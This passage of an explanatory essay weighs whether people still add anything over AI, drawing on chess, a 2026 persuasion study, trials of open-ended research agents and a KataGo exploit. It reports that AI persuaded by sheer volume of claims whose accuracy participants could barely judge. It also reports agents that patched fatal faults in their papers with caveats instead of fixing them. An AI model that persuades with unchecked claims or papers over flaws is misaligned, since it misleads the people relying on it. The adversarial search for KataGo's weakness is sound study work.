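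People often cite that tournament as proof that a person and a machine together will beat a machine alone. Engines have since become far stronger, and few experts now think a person can improve on a leading engine's moves at normal playing speed. In official correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly all top-level games end in draws, which can't show whether the people contributed anything. Human skill at chess did not decline over those years, so how much a person could add depended on the quality of the machine.

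### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and AI models persuade others in almost 19,000 typed conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that tried to change their minds, and rated the policy again. The team measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change that followed a chat about a neutral topic.

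| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been chance. No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's. Each person had only about two dozen conversations, and the method pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group's average. A separate analysis without this adjustment also found no sign that anyone beat the AI.

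The AI also raised more money. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI model increased the average gift to Save the Children by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity increased it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues then restricted the AI to the debaters' speed and length, much as Firestone recommends. Normally the AI replied in under a second with 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more.

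The tie suggests that the AI's lead came mainly from how much it wrote, and that it was about as persuasive per word as some of the best debaters in the world. Whether to count speed depends on the question. A campaign seeking votes would count it, because any source of advantage helps, while a psychologist comparing skill at choosing arguments would hold speed and length equal.

For this task, the study meets the demanding standard in Good's definition, which compares the machine with the best people. The result doesn't cover speech, or persuasion by someone the listener already trusts. Success at persuasion also doesn't show that the arguments were accurate. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which claims were false. When the team asked participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had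 fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep the human persuaders separate from the AI, so the study didn't test whether a person could improve the AI's arguments.

### Research

AI systems did much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful computers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

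The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered this part of a survey had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas much like the original authors', then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half their model budget unspent.

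The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later named. But the AI reviewers listed the fatal faults among dozens of minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of changing course. So the experts helped partly by seeing which faults mattered. We can't tell how good the AI reviewers' judgement was overall, because they never had a good paper to assess.

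The result is evidence against AI dominance over expert researchers at the time, but it rests on only two questions. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways, so the problem was probably not limited to one model. Another weakness is that no human team worked under the same limits. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and many good researchers would fail to produce a publishable paper in six days. The unspent budget and the early decisions suggest that time wasn't the agents' main problem, but confirming this would require a human comparison.

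OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on such agents in everyday use at the company. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure comes from OpenAI's own AI classifier and leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

Researchers may intervene even when an agent doesn't need help. Suppose agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, and researchers intervene in 33 of those 60. The agents could do only 27 alone if every intervention was necessary, but might have managed all 60 if the researchers were merely impatient or had changed their minds about what they wanted. To find out how often agents need help, OpenAI would have to let them do a random sample of tasks without intervention. High-level planning also made up only a tiny share of what the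 agents wrote, perhaps because they were bad at it or because researchers preferred to do it themselves.

### How quickly results date

Findings that people still add something tend to become outdated as AI improves. In a study published in 2021, an AI system debated professionals and could not match them. A review of early experiments, published in 2023, found that AI was no more persuasive than people on average. By 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues could not find a person who did better than their models. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, so a figure covering six months was already partly out of date when it was published. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models and can use questions whose answers aren't yet public.

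A finding that people have no advantage over AI can also become outdated. The Go program KataGo had been in public use for about three years, with professionals studying its moves, before Wang and colleagues showed that it would lose to a trick an expert could learn from game records. A program trained to look for weaknesses found the trick, which nobody had discovered by playing well. Few of the tasks on which AI now beats people have had a comparable search.
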